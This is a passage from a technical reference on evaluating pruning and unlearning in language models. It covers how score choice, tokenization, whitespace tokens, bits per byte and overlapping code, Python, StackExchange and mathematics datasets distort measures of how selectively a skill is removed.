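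Siam and colleagues point out that this score can be the same for neurons with very different activity on the target. A neuron with mean activations of 0.5 on the target and 0.8 on the distractors can score the same as one with 0.1 and 0.4, because the difference is the same. Pruning can therefore delete neurons that the target skill uses a good deal. Their method still preserved more of the target skill than either of two random prunings, in every model and at every level. A method no better than random would beat both random runs in all four models only about once in 81 tries, treating the models as independent.

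They tested the mathematics models on about 1,300 word problems from GSM8K and the code models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the hidden tests on the first attempt. The table shows the scores before pruning and after the deletion of 35 percent of neurons, with four ways to express the loss:

| Model | Before | After | Points lost | Relative drop | Log-odds lost | Error rate multiplied by |
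|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B mathematics | 94.47% | 57.85% | 36.6 | 39% | 2.52 | 7.6 |
| 7B code | 85.37% | 43.29% | 42.1 | 49% | 2.03 | 3.9 |
| 1.5B mathematics | 84.00% | 22.37% | 61.6 | 73% | 2.90 | 4.9 |
| 1.5B code | 62.80% | 6.71% | 56.1 | 89% | 3.16 | 2.5 |

No two of the four measures rank the models in the same order. Among the 7B models, code lost more than mathematics in points and in relative terms, but less in log-odds. At 25 percent pruning, the relative drops were 30 percent for code and 12 percent for mathematics, but the losses in log-odds were nearly equal, at 1.37 and 1.26.

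Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue that the smallest effect in a two-by-two comparison like this is always uninterpretable. Here the smallest effect is the one of interest, code's extra loss of 5 points. Pruning lowered the 7B models' scores by about 39 points on average, and the two tests differed by about 12 points on average.

Sampling error adds to the doubt, because HumanEval has only 164 problems. The gap between the two relative drops is 10.5 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 20. The gap in log-odds is 0.49 in the opposite direction, with an interval of about −0.1 to 1.1. The data don't establish whether the 7B code model or the 7B mathematics model was more fragile.

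Siam and colleagues also concluded that larger models tolerate pruning better. At 35 percent pruning, this holds in both subjects for the relative drop and for log-odds. For code, it holds at every lower level too. The mathematics results are less consistent:

| Neurons deleted | Relative drop, 7B | Relative drop, 1.5B | Log-odds lost, 7B | Log-odds lost, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
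| 20% | 9% | 18% | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 27% | 44% | 2.05 | 1.76 |
| 35% | 39% | 73% | 2.52 | 2.90 |

In log-odds, the larger mathematics model lost more than the smaller one at every level up to 30 percent. Those differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that the smaller model was more fragile. If fragility is measured by growth in the error rate, the larger model was more fragile in both subjects, even at 35 percent, because it began with so few errors that even moderate damage multiplied them.

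Comparing models that start with similar scores avoids much of this problem. Before pruning, the 7B code model and the 1.5B mathematics model scored within 1.4 points of each other. After 35 percent pruning, they were 21 points apart, and the mathematics model had lost more on all four measures. The models differ in both size and subject, so this comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

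### How much did fine-tuning restore?

After pruning, Siam and colleagues trained the models again on the target skill using LoRA, a cheap method that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They measured recovery as a relative gain:

(score after training − score before training)/(score before training)

By this measure, the most heavily damaged models recovered best. Dividing by the loss instead gives a different picture. For the models with 35 percent of neurons deleted:

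| Model | Pruned | After fine-tuning | Relative gain | Share of lost points regained | Share of lost log-odds regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B mathematics | 57.85% | 73.84% | 28% | 44% | 29% |
| 1.5B mathematics | 22.37% | 51.25% | 129% | 47% | 45% |
| 7B code | 43.29% | 68.29% | 58% | 59% | 51% |
| 1.5B code | 6.71% | 31.10% | 363% | 43% | 58% |

The small code model went from 11 solved problems to 51, and the large one from 71 to 112, so they gained almost the same number (40 and 41). The small model's gain is 363 percent and the large one's only 58 percent because pruning had left the small model with a much lower starting score. The small model regained a smaller share of its lost points than the large one did (43 percent against 59), but a slightly larger share of its lost log-odds.

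Recovery is harder to compare reliably between the two subjects, because the code models trained with a learning rate ten times as high and with larger LoRA matrices. The mathematics models also trained on GSM8K's own training problems, while the code models trained on a different dataset from the one used to test them. The results don't include intact models given the same extra training, so it is unclear how much of each gain was recovered ability and how much was improvement that an intact model would also have shown.

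Siam and colleagues note that the small code model did better after fine-tuning if they had first deleted 10 or 15 percent of its neurons than if they had deleted only 5 percent. It solved 83 problems after the 10 percent deletion, 84 after 15 percent and 80 after 5 percent. With 164 problems and a single run of each experiment, a difference of three or four is well within chance.

### Did losing 10 percent of neurons destroy only the target skill?

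To test whether the target skill depended on particular neurons, Siam and colleagues reversed the procedure and deleted the neurons with the highest scores. Performance on the target came close to failing when about 5 percent were gone and collapsed near 10 percent, while performance on the distractors stayed relatively stable. They concluded that critical information for the task is concentrated in a small part of the network.

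However, they scored the two kinds of task very differently. A mathematics answer had to match exactly, and a program had to pass every test. For the distractors, they used software that compares meanings to measure how similar the pruned model's response was to the intact model's. If a pruned model changed a date from 1912 to 1921 in an otherwise identical answer, the answer would probably still score high, while a similar slip in a mathematics problem would score zero. The similarity measure also doesn't check whether either response is correct. Some loss of reading comprehension could therefore have gone unnoticed, so the word "only" isn't justified.

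The result still supports a weaker conclusion, that the two sets of neurons contribute differently to the two kinds of task, though it doesn't show how differently. Deleting the low-scoring neurons preserved far more of the target skill than deleting the high-scoring ones, but it changed the distractor responses more. Each kind of pruned model did better than the other on one measure, so they are a reversed pair. No order-preserving change to either scale can remove that reversal, so the different scoring methods can't explain it.

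It is also unclear how much of the collapse was a loss of knowledge. Pruned models often got stuck repeating the same symbols or phrases, which Siam and colleagues call a trap. Sometimes a model reasoned its way to an answer and then failed to stop, and sometimes it began repeating before it had finished reasoning.

The large mathematics model kept much of its knowledge even when it could rarely produce fluent output. With 35 percent of the low-scoring neurons gone, it got trapped in an endless loop on 99.55 percent of problems but still answered 57.85 percent correctly, so nearly every correct answer must have come before the loop began. If the test had required the model to stop after answering, it would have scored less than half a percent, and its relative drop would have been over 99 percent instead of 39. Fine-tuning cut the share of trapped responses to 18 percent, and accuracy rose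 by 16 points.

The code models' trap rates are harder to connect to their scores because the rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which fits a sample of 200 prompts but not HumanEval's 164 problems.

When Siam and colleagues deleted the high-scoring neurons, the collapsed models produced traps and incoherent text as well as wrong answers. A model that can't finish a sentence about arithmetic will score zero even if it still has the knowledge to solve the problem. One way to distinguish lost knowledge from lost ability to write an answer would be to compare the probabilities the pruned model gives to the correct answer and a wrong one, without asking it to write a solution.

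### Do harder problems fail first?

Recent work on much newer models suggests that they often do, even within one subject. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gave pruned models 512 attempts at each programming problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. It used HumanEval+, which adds more tests to HumanEval's short problems, and LiveCodeBench, which has more demanding ones. With 30 percent of feed-forward neurons deleted, the models kept these shares of their original scores:

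| Model | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 97.5% | 67.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 59.2% |

The same pruning therefore removed either 2.5 or 32 percent of the Qwen model's coding ability, depending on the test. The pattern had exceptions when the researchers deleted whole expert blocks from the Qwen model instead.

Counting the best of 512 attempts probably exaggerates the contrast. Suppose a model's chance of solving an easy problem falls from 90 to 1 percent per attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 512 is still

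1 − 0.99^512

or over 99 percent. The score would barely change even though the model had become almost useless to someone who wanted one reliable answer. A hard problem with a low success rate to begin with has much less room to fall before the model stops solving it at all.

Harder problems also usually require longer answers, which give a damaged model more chances to go wrong. To separate the effects of difficulty and length, *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* also compares problems that the intact model solved about equally often.

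*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) pruned ten models and found that performance declined most gradually on reasoning tasks and dropped sharply on question answering. The larger, older models lost little reasoning performance until pruning reached 50 to 60 percent. If reasoning is the harder ability, this is the opposite of what the resource explanation predicts.

A task can also look robust because the model had little ability to lose. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) describes performance on PAWS, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, as robust to pruning. Accuracy stayed around 44 percent at most pruning levels and rose to 55.75 percent when 80 percent of the weights were removed. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. The two scores also add up to almost 100, as they would if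 the model gave one answer to every question and later switched to the other. The model probably had no ability at this task at any pruning level.

Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that small differences are also hard to detect when a task is so easy that performance is at its ceiling.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Some of the steep drops on hard tasks come from how researchers score those tasks. When an answer has several parts and counts only if every part is right, small losses on each part compound into a larger loss on the whole. Suppose a command has four parts and a model gets each right 98 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole command right 0.98^4, or 92 percent, of the time. After pruning, it gets each part right 90 percent of the time and the whole command right 66 percent of the time. The relative drop is 8 percent for each part and 29 percent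 for the whole.

In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) pruned four models, fine-tuned them, and tested them on more than 19,500 examples of smart-home control. A correct action had to specify an operation, a device, an argument and a value. Zhang and Lange scored these parts separately. For example, to dim a bedroom lamp to 30 percent, a model has to choose the lamp, select its brightness setting and enter the right number.

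The pruned models lost specific details before they lost the general intent. A model might still recognize a request to dim a light but choose the wrong lamp. An all-or-nothing score would count this the same as an unrelated response. Heavy pruning also made some models systematically refuse requests, which lowers accuracy without showing that the models had lost the ability to carry them out.

The effect is much larger for long answers. If a model predicts each token of a 100-token program correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole program right 90 percent of the time. At 99 percent per token, that falls to 37 percent. This calculation overstates the loss for real programs, because most can be written correctly in many ways, but a drop of less than 1 percent in next-token accuracy could still cut scores by more than half on a test like HumanEval.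 A 35 percent fall in next-token accuracy on code, like the one Pochinkov and Schoots reported for OPT, therefore probably means much more damage than a 35 percent fall on HumanEval.

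## How do tokenization and common tokens change the result?

Next-token accuracy, the score behind the separability figures, counts every token equally. In a program, a space at the start of a line carries as much weight as the name of a function. The number of such spaces depends partly on the tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, so two models can score differently on the same file for reasons that have nothing to do with programming. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

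### How tokenizers divide code and prose

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. Developers start with single bytes, find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merge it into a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary is full.

The outcome depends on the sample. OPT uses the tokenizer from GPT-2, which OpenAI built from web pages. Pythia uses one from an earlier EleutherAI model. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe how they built that tokenizer from the Pile, which includes code and scientific papers, and gave it tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. Here is how the two divide a line of Python that starts with eight spaces and continues "return x + 1":

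| Tokenizer | Indentation | Rest of the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | seven single spaces | " return", " x", " +", " 1" | 11 tokens |
| Pythia | one run of eight spaces | "return", " x", " +", " 1" | 5 tokens |

OPT's tokenizer attaches the eighth space to "return". Suppose both models predict the whole line correctly, and damage then leaves each able to predict only the indentation. The OPT model now gets 7 of 11 tokens right, a relative drop of 36 percent. The Pythia model gets 1 of 5 right, a drop of 80 percent, although both have lost the same part of the line.

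Black and colleagues counted tokens in each part of the Pile, with and without those made up entirely of whitespace. The whitespace share follows from their counts:

| Text | OPT's tokenizer | Pythia's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Code from GitHub | 32% | 17% |
| The rest of the Pile | 9% | 5% |
| Web pages only | 4% | 4% |

Pythia's tokenizer uses 23 percent fewer tokens for the code and almost exactly the same number for the web pages. Other tokenizers differ even more. *TokSuite* (2025) lists four treatments of whitespace, one of which reduces every run of spaces to a single space. A model with that tokenizer gets no information about how deeply Python code is indented.

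### How easy tokens hold up a score

Before pruning, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model predicts about 70 percent of code tokens and 51 percent of general-text tokens correctly. For the Galactica model of the same size, the figures are about 75 and 49 percent. Accuracy is higher on code partly because some code tokens can be predicted with little knowledge of programming.

To see how this affects a removal percentage, suppose that half of all code tokens are trivial and the model gets 95 percent of them right, while the other half carry the content of the program and it gets 46 percent of those right. Its overall accuracy is

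0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 46 = 70.5 percent

If the model then fails on every content token, it still scores 47.5 percent. That is a relative drop of only 33 percent, even though the model can no longer write a program.

The largest OPT model's 35 percent drop on code could therefore mean that it could no longer predict nearly anything except layout and punctuation, or that it had lost about a third of its accuracy on every kind of token. The later drop of 80 percent is less ambiguous, because in this example it would leave an accuracy of 14 percent, and the model would have to fail on most of the trivial tokens too.

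Easy tokens can also exaggerate a removal. Suppose the smaller OPT model loses only its ability to predict whitespace, which it previously got right 95 percent of the time. With the whitespace shares above, its accuracy would fall from 70 to 40 percent on code and from 51 to 42 percent on text, relative drops of 43 and 17 percent. The gap between those drops is 26 points. Pruning attention neurons in this model produced a maximum gap of 28.4 points, so in principle whitespace could account for most of it.

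Common tokens also raise the accuracy floor. A model that always predicted a single space would be right on much of the 32 percent of OPT's code tokens that are whitespace. If that strategy scored 20 percent, a fall in accuracy from 70 to 45.5 percent would be a 35 percent relative drop, but a 49 percent drop after subtracting the floor from both scores. The same strategy would score much lower on prose, so the two axes of a pruning trajectory have different floors.

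Removing the easy tokens wouldn't make code and prose equally predictable. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) reports an experiment that removed keywords, operators and punctuation from code, and punctuation and grammatical words such as articles from English. The remaining code was even more repetitive relative to English than before. Programmers evidently repeat names as well as syntax.

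### Skipping the 50 most common tokens

Pochinkov and Schoots tried to reduce the influence of easy tokens with Skip50 scores, which leave out every position where the correct token is one of the 50 most common in the dataset. They sampled enough text to leave 100,000 predictions after the exclusions. Their list for general text includes the newline, the comma, "the" and "of". Their Python list includes brackets, the equals sign, "import", "self" and "License", which appears in the copyright notices at the top of many files.

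Common tokens aren't always trivial. The Python list also includes the digits 0, 1 and 2, so Skip50 can leave out a mistake about whether a loop starts at 0 or 1. Skip50 also keeps some tokens that are rare but easy. Black and colleagues found that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "MERCHANTABILITY", a word from standard software licences, into five pieces. After the first piece or two, the rest are easy to guess.

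The 2023 experiments also had a mistake. Pochinkov acknowledged switching to similar datasets without recounting the common tokens, so the skipped tokens weren't exactly the 50 most common. Pochinkov thought the results were still qualitatively accurate, which is plausible because spaces, commas and "the" would be near the top of the list for almost any similar dataset, and the error would mostly affect tokens near the bottom.

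The 2024 paper gives its lists only for OPT and calls them approximate. Pythia's list would have to differ, because indents of 4, 8 and 12 spaces are separate tokens in its vocabulary and could take up several of the 50 places. Skip50 may therefore remove a different amount of easy material from each model's score.

Skip50 helps explain why the smallest models in the 2023 experiments levelled off at about 30 percent on the top-ten test. The damaged models may have kept listing the most common tokens among their ten guesses, whatever the text. This explanation is simpler than Pochinkov's suspicion that some skill useful for both code and text was responsible, and it fits the results for the smallest OPT model. There, the curves for removing code and for removing everything else were roughly mirror images under Skip50, but not under the ordinary top-ten test.

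### Do the gaps survive without the common tokens?

Pochinkov and Schoots report maximum gaps for three models under two scoring systems:

| Neurons deleted | Model | All tokens, top guess, 50 rounds | Skip50, top ten guesses, 20 rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 65.6 | +6.0 |
| Feed-forward | Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 65.6 | +13.2 |
| Feed-forward | Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 38.7 | −7.5 |
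| Attention | OPT-1.3B | 28.4 | 37.6 | +9.2 |
| Attention | Galactica-1.3B | 41.7 | 35.0 | −6.7 |
| Attention | Pythia-1.4B | 46.6 | 37.4 | −9.2 |

The columns differ in their use of Skip50, the number of guesses accepted, and the number of rounds, so we can't attribute the changes to Skip50 alone. Accepting ten guesses makes the test more lenient. If the shorter runs also deleted 2 percent of neurons per round, they stopped with 60 percent of the neurons left. Stopping early can only lower a maximum, so it might explain Pythia's fall but not Galactica's rise. If each round instead deleted more neurons, the researchers updated their importance scores less often, which could have moved the gap in either direction.

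Galactica's rise also calls for caution, because its feed-forward figure and its figure for deleting whole attention heads (15.1) both match OPT's exactly. The matches could be a coincidence or a copying error.

The choice of score affects how the models rank. For attention pruning, OPT has by far the smallest gap in the first column but narrowly the largest in the second. Feed-forward pruning's advantage over attention pruning is more stable in OPT, at 31 points in one column and 28 in the other. In Galactica it grows from 11 points to 31, and in Pythia the two kinds of pruning are about equal in both columns.

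Rescoring the same runs gives a cleaner comparison. When Pochinkov and Schoots replotted their main trajectories with Skip50 and ten guesses, the pruning looked slightly more selective. The gap between code and text should have shrunk if it had come mainly from spaces and punctuation, so this is good evidence that selective pruning damages more than layout. OPT's larger attention gap under Skip50 suggests that whitespace isn't the main explanation there either.

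### From perplexity to bits per byte

The unit can change the impression as much as the choice of tokens does. When code perplexity in the largest OPT model had risen 64-fold, text perplexity had doubled, so the damage to code looked 32 times as large as the damage to text. In loss, it looked only six times as large. Loss rose by 4.16 nats per token for code and 0.69 for text when calculated with natural logarithms, which is 6 bits and 1 bit after dividing by ln 2.

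Perplexity ratios also depend heavily on token length. If another tokenizer split the same code into half as many tokens and the total loss stayed the same, the loss per token would double. The increase would then be 12 bits per token instead of 6, and perplexity would rise 4,096-fold instead of 64-fold.

Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer. In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. If a text has T tokens and B bytes, and the average loss is ℓ nats per token, the total loss is T × ℓ nats, so

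bits per byte = (T/B) × ℓ/ln 2

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, recommend this measure for their dataset. They report GPT-2's and GPT-3's results both as perplexities and as bits per byte, which makes it possible to work out that GPT-2's tokenizer uses about 0.44 tokens per byte of GitHub code. For the rest of the Pile, the figure is about 0.28. OPT has the same tokenizer, so its losses can be converted too:

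| Intact OPT-1.3B | Loss per token (nats) | Bits per token | Tokens per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.88 | 2.71 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| General text | 2.52 | 3.64 | 0.28 | 1.02 |

Code is easier for this model than general text per token, but harder per byte. It looked easier partly because the tokenizer splits it into many small, predictable pieces. The conversion from tokens to bytes is approximate because Pochinkov and Schoots took their code from a different GitHub collection. Code is still harder per byte as long as that collection has more than about 0.38 tokens per byte.

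After the same conversion, the largest OPT model's extra loss is about 2.6 bits per byte for code and 0.28 for text, a ratio of about nine. That is the third ratio for the same pruned model, after 32 and 6. But converting to bits per byte doesn't change the percentage increase in loss on a single dataset, because T/B is the same before and after pruning and cancels out.

Nor does it make different subjects equally predictable. Gao and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models of identical design on different data:

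| Training data | Bits per byte on GitHub code | Bits per byte on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| CC-100, filtered web pages | 1.65 | 1.09 |

Code is much easier to predict than web text for the first model and much harder for the second. Adding one bit per byte on code would nearly triple the first model's loss but increase the second's by only 61 percent. We can't tell from either the absolute or the percentage increase which model would lose more ability.

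For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against comparing raw scores across datasets. To find GPT-3's weak subjects, they measured how far its loss on each dataset exceeded its loss on a reference set of web text. They then subtracted the same difference for a smaller model trained on the Pile, as an estimate of how much harder the dataset was intrinsically than the reference set. A pruning study could use this method, but it would need a second model that had learned both subjects well.

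### Is bits per byte fair to every tokenizer?

Researchers still use bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) does on more than 18,000 documents. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, argue that it isn't neutral. Their test uses untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability. Each token then costs log₂ V bits, and the score is

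bits per byte = (T/B) × log₂ V

On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best, even though none of these models has learned anything. A neutral measure would give them all the same score.

The test also shows a difference between OPT's tokenizer and Pythia's. Both vocabularies have about 50,000 tokens, so an untrained model's loss is 15.6 bits per token with either one. On GitHub code, that comes to 6.9 bits per byte with OPT's tokenizer and 5.3 with Pythia's. On web pages, both come to 3.6. Pythia's loss on code is lower before any training because its tokenizer's vocabulary already includes common code patterns.

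Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score would remove the head start, but two models with identical predictions for every text could then get different scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo want a measure to give its best score only to the true probabilities, score identical predictions identically, and make untrained models tie. They prove that no measure can do all three if the untrained models make different predictions, as they do here. Bits per byte doesn't make untrained models tie. It is still a sound measure of how well a model and its tokenizer together predict a text, but a lower figure for Pythia than for OPT wouldn't show that Pythia's network had learned more.

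Lower bits per byte doesn't necessarily mean better programming either. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 models that had the same layers and were trained on the same documents but used different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and test score was −0.28 for HumanEval's programming problems and −0.30 for GSM8K's mathematics problems. A perfect relationship would be −1, since lower bits per byte is better. The test scores were noisy, which weakens any correlation, and the models differed in tokenizer rather than in how damaged they were, so these results don't show that loss is a poor guide to what pruning does to a single model.

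On multiple-choice questions, they found one reason for the mismatch. The loss on a correct answer depends on how likely the model is to give any of the listed options and how likely it is to choose the right one among them. Accuracy depends only on the second, but most of the differences in bits per byte between tokenizers came from the first. Similarly, if pruning made a model less likely to answer in the expected form, its loss would rise even if it still ranked the right option first.

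### Which tokens should a model forget?

Unlearning researchers face the same problem during training. Standard methods lower the probability of every token in a forget text. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) points out that this penalizes punctuation and articles as much as the words that contain the knowledge.

Average loss can't distinguish a model that has forgotten a specific fact from one that has become slightly worse at predicting every token. Suppose the only token worth forgetting in an eight-token sentence is the name of someone's birthplace. Raising the loss on that token by 8 nats raises the average by 1 nat and makes the name about 3,000 times less probable. Raising the loss on all eight tokens by 1 nat raises the average by the same amount, but the name stays more than a third as probable as before, and the model gets worse at ordinary grammar.

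Several recent methods therefore give each token a weight z between 0 and 1 and minimize

retain loss + sum over forget tokens of (z × forget loss)

They differ in how they choose z:

- *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) divides each forget text into unwanted words and general words, and targets only the unwanted ones.
- *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) bases the weights on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is.
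- *Unlearning What Matters* selects the tokens whose predictions are most sensitive to the presence of the targeted knowledge.
- Yüce and colleagues treat a token as worth forgetting if the model can unlearn it without getting worse on the retain set.

Researchers could use similar weights to measure removal, by averaging accuracy or loss over only the tokens that matter. This is fairly simple for a fact such as a birthplace but harder for programming. In Python, four spaces can determine whether a line runs once or a thousand times, so a score that ignored whitespace would miss part of the skill. Researchers could avoid choosing a single set of weights by reporting separate accuracies for whitespace, punctuation, keywords and names. This would also show whether a 35 percent drop came from a broad loss of programming ability or only from errors in spacing.

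## What happens when the two domains overlap, as code and mathematics do?

Choosing which tokens to count still leaves the question of which domain a token belongs to. A comment in a Python program is English, a forum post may contain a few lines of code, and a program that finds prime numbers takes some mathematics to write. When the forget set and the retain set have something in common, removing one ability damages the other even if the method works perfectly. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

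Two domains can overlap in three ways:

- Shared data: the same kind of text is in both sets. For example, a dataset of code in general includes Python files.
- Embedded content: texts from one domain contain passages from the other, such as English comments in code.
- Shared skill: the texts may have nothing in common, but the model uses the same ability for both. Keeping track of what x stands for is useful in a program and in an equation.

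Researchers can reduce shared data and embedded content by choosing or cleaning their datasets differently, but this won't reduce a shared skill, which is a property of the model. All three lower a separability percentage, and the percentage alone doesn't show which of them is responsible.

### How shared data caps the score

Suppose that 10 percent of the general text is code, and that a method removes all of a model's coding ability and nothing else. Accuracy on code falls to zero, and accuracy on general text falls to 90 percent of its original value because the model fails on the code in it. On Pochinkov's graph, the trajectory runs in a straight line from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0) and then left along the bottom. The region under it is a triangle 0.1 wide and 1 high, so its area is 0.05, or 0.1 after doubling. Perfect removal therefore scores 90 percent, and it would score 70 percent if 30 percent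 of the general text were code.

The same thing happens to imperfect methods. Let t be the fraction of accuracy that remains on text without any code, c the fraction that remains on code, and w the share of code in the general text. The fraction that remains on the mixed text is

(1 − w) · t + w · c

Putting this into the area formula gives

measured separability = (1 − w) × separability from text without code

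The maximum gap shrinks by the same factor. If, in addition, a share v of the code dataset is actually general text, the factor becomes 1 − w − v.

In the 2023 experiments, Pochinkov left the code in the general text and acknowledged that this might have made the results look worse. Pochinkov and Schoots put the share of code in the Pile at around 10 percent, but w is code's share of the model's correct predictions, which could be higher. If the 10 percent is a share of bytes, code makes up about 15 percent of the tokens, because OPT's tokenizer splits code into smaller pieces. The intact model also predicts code tokens more accurately, which raises w to about 19 percent.

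| Share of correct predictions that come from code | Highest possible score | A measured 65% corresponds to | A measured 75% corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% | 72% | 83% |
| 19% | 81% | 80% | 93% |
| 30% | 70% | 93% | impossible |

The correction adds 7 to 18 points, so the 65 to 75 percent figure probably understates how well the method separated code from text without code. The correction treats the code in the Pile as equivalent to the code in the forget set, although they came from different collections.

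The code filter in the 2024 paper removed only text labelled as coming from GitHub. The PyPI download page for Pochinkov's software, *separability*, lists the Pile with and without GitHub as separate datasets. Some code remains because other parts of the Pile also contain it, such as posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Pochinkov and Schoots expected a more thorough filter to improve their results slightly.

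Shared data needn't cause the method to delete the wrong neurons. Suppose a neuron's mean absolute activation is f on code and g on text without code. Its forget-to-retain ratio on the mixed data is

f / ((1 − w) · g + w · f)

This ratio rises whenever f/g rises, so the neurons stay in the same order. When w is 10 percent, a neuron that responds only to code gets a ratio of 10 instead of the enormous ratio it would get on clean data, but it is still deleted first. The error here is in the measurement, and testing the same pruned models on cleaner text would correct it.

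### English inside the code dataset

The code came from CodeParrot's *GitHub Code Dataset*, which has 115 million files in about 30 languages. CodeParrot identified languages by file extension and counted Markdown, a simple document format, as one of them. The dataset has more Markdown files (8.5 million) than Python files (7.2 million). Markdown and HTML, the format of web pages, together make up about 17 percent of all files.

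Many of these documents describe software and include code examples, so treating them all as general text would be wrong. If they were pure prose, Markdown alone would make v about 7 percent, and with code making up 10 percent of the general text, the highest possible score would be about 83 percent.

Programs contain English too. In Pochinkov and Schoots's approximate list of the most common Python tokens, "the" is eleventh, and "of", "to" and "and" are also in the top 50. In 2023, when Pochinkov tried to keep coding ability and delete everything else, progress stalled even in the larger models. Pochinkov suspected that code comments were one reason, because predicting them takes a good knowledge of English.

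That explanation is plausible, but the overlap can't account for every difference between the two directions, because it shrinks the score by the same factor, 1 − w − v, whichever ability a researcher removes. In the same experiments, deleting attention neurons worked much better for removing code than for keeping it, in models of every size. Something besides the mixture of texts must have caused that difference, perhaps the way the method chose neurons, or code relying more on attention neurons that also serve general text.

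### Python against code in general

The dataset that Pochinkov used for code in general also includes Python files. They make up 6.0 percent of its data (52 of 873 gigabytes) and 6.3 percent of its files. The highest possible score for separating Python from code is therefore about 94 percent.

The share of Python files in any particular test could have been different, because Pochinkov's samples held about 100 texts each. A random sample of that size could easily include from 2 to 11 Python files, which would put the cap between 89 and 98 percent.

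All of these caps are far too high to explain the results. The best Python figures were 25 to 35 percent, and correcting for a 94 percent cap raises them only to about 27 to 37 percent. Shared data alone would produce a cap of 35 percent only if Python made up 65 percent of the code.

Embedded content could lower the cap further. Programs in different languages contain similar comments and copyright notices, and removing Python shouldn't affect a model's ability to predict those. Suppose that such material accounts for 30 percent of correct predictions in every language. Perfect removal would then leave 30 percent of the accuracy on Python files, and the cap would be

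0.94 × 0.70 = 66 percent

This is still almost twice the best figure. The rest of the shortfall must come from shared skill or from a poor choice of neurons. Shared skill is a natural explanation, because variables, loops and functions work similarly in many programming languages. Some models use the same attention head to pass along a variable's type in both Python and Java.

A better test would leave Python out of the retain set and compare it with other languages one at a time. If Python were easier to separate from Haskell, which works quite differently, than from Ruby, that would be evidence of shared skill. Scoring comments separately from the program itself would also help.

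### What the Mistral matrix shows

A single pair of datasets gives little idea of where a model's own boundaries lie. Pochinkov and colleagues pruned Mistral 7B for each kind of text and measured the effect on all the others. They aimed to cut accuracy on the targeted text by about 20 percent, and most of the targets kept 77 to 82 percent of their original accuracy.

StackExchange and code make a useful pair, because StackExchange posts mix English explanations with pieces of code:

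| Text that pruning targeted | Accuracy remaining on code | Accuracy remaining on StackExchange |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 78% | 86% |
| StackExchange | 76% | 77% |

Pruning that targeted StackExchange reduced performance on code as much as on StackExchange itself. But pruning that targeted code reduced performance on code by 22 percent and on StackExchange by only 14 percent, about two thirds as much.

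Embedded content would produce an asymmetry like this. StackExchange posts contain code, so a model that can no longer handle them has probably lost some ability with code. But a model that has lost some ability with code can still predict the English parts of the posts. Embedded content probably doesn't explain all of the asymmetry, though. If pruning for code had not affected accuracy on English, code would have to supply 14/22, or 64 percent, of the correct predictions on StackExchange. That seems high for a site where people mostly ask and answer questions in sentences. If the pruning also reduced accuracy on English by 5 percent, the required share would fall to 53 percent.

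These four numbers don't establish that code and StackExchange depend on different neurons at all. The model pruned to lower accuracy on StackExchange did worse on both kinds of text than the other model, so the difference could be that it was damaged more. Pruning also stopped at a fixed loss of accuracy, not a fixed number of deleted neurons. If one kind of text takes more deletions to reach that loss, pruning for it will tend to do more damage everywhere.

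The matrix also includes multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU. (The abstract algebra scores are no help here, because the intact model was barely better than guessing.)

| Text that pruning targeted | Elementary mathematics score remaining | High-school mathematics score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 94% | 94% |
| arXiv papers | 80% | 86% |

Pruning for arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, hurt mathematics more than pruning for code did, which isn't surprising because the papers contain a lot of mathematics. At first sight, the model's mathematical ability seems to depend much more on whatever it uses for scientific papers than on whatever it uses for code.

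The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Suppose the intact Mistral model got 40 percent, or 151, of MMLU's 378 elementary mathematics questions right. It would then have got about 142 right after pruning for code and 121 after pruning for arXiv. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives the difference of 21 answers a standard error of about 13. On the 270 high-school questions, the same assumptions give a difference of 9 answers with a standard error of 11. Scores were lower after pruning for arXiv on both sets of questions, but chance could account for both differences.

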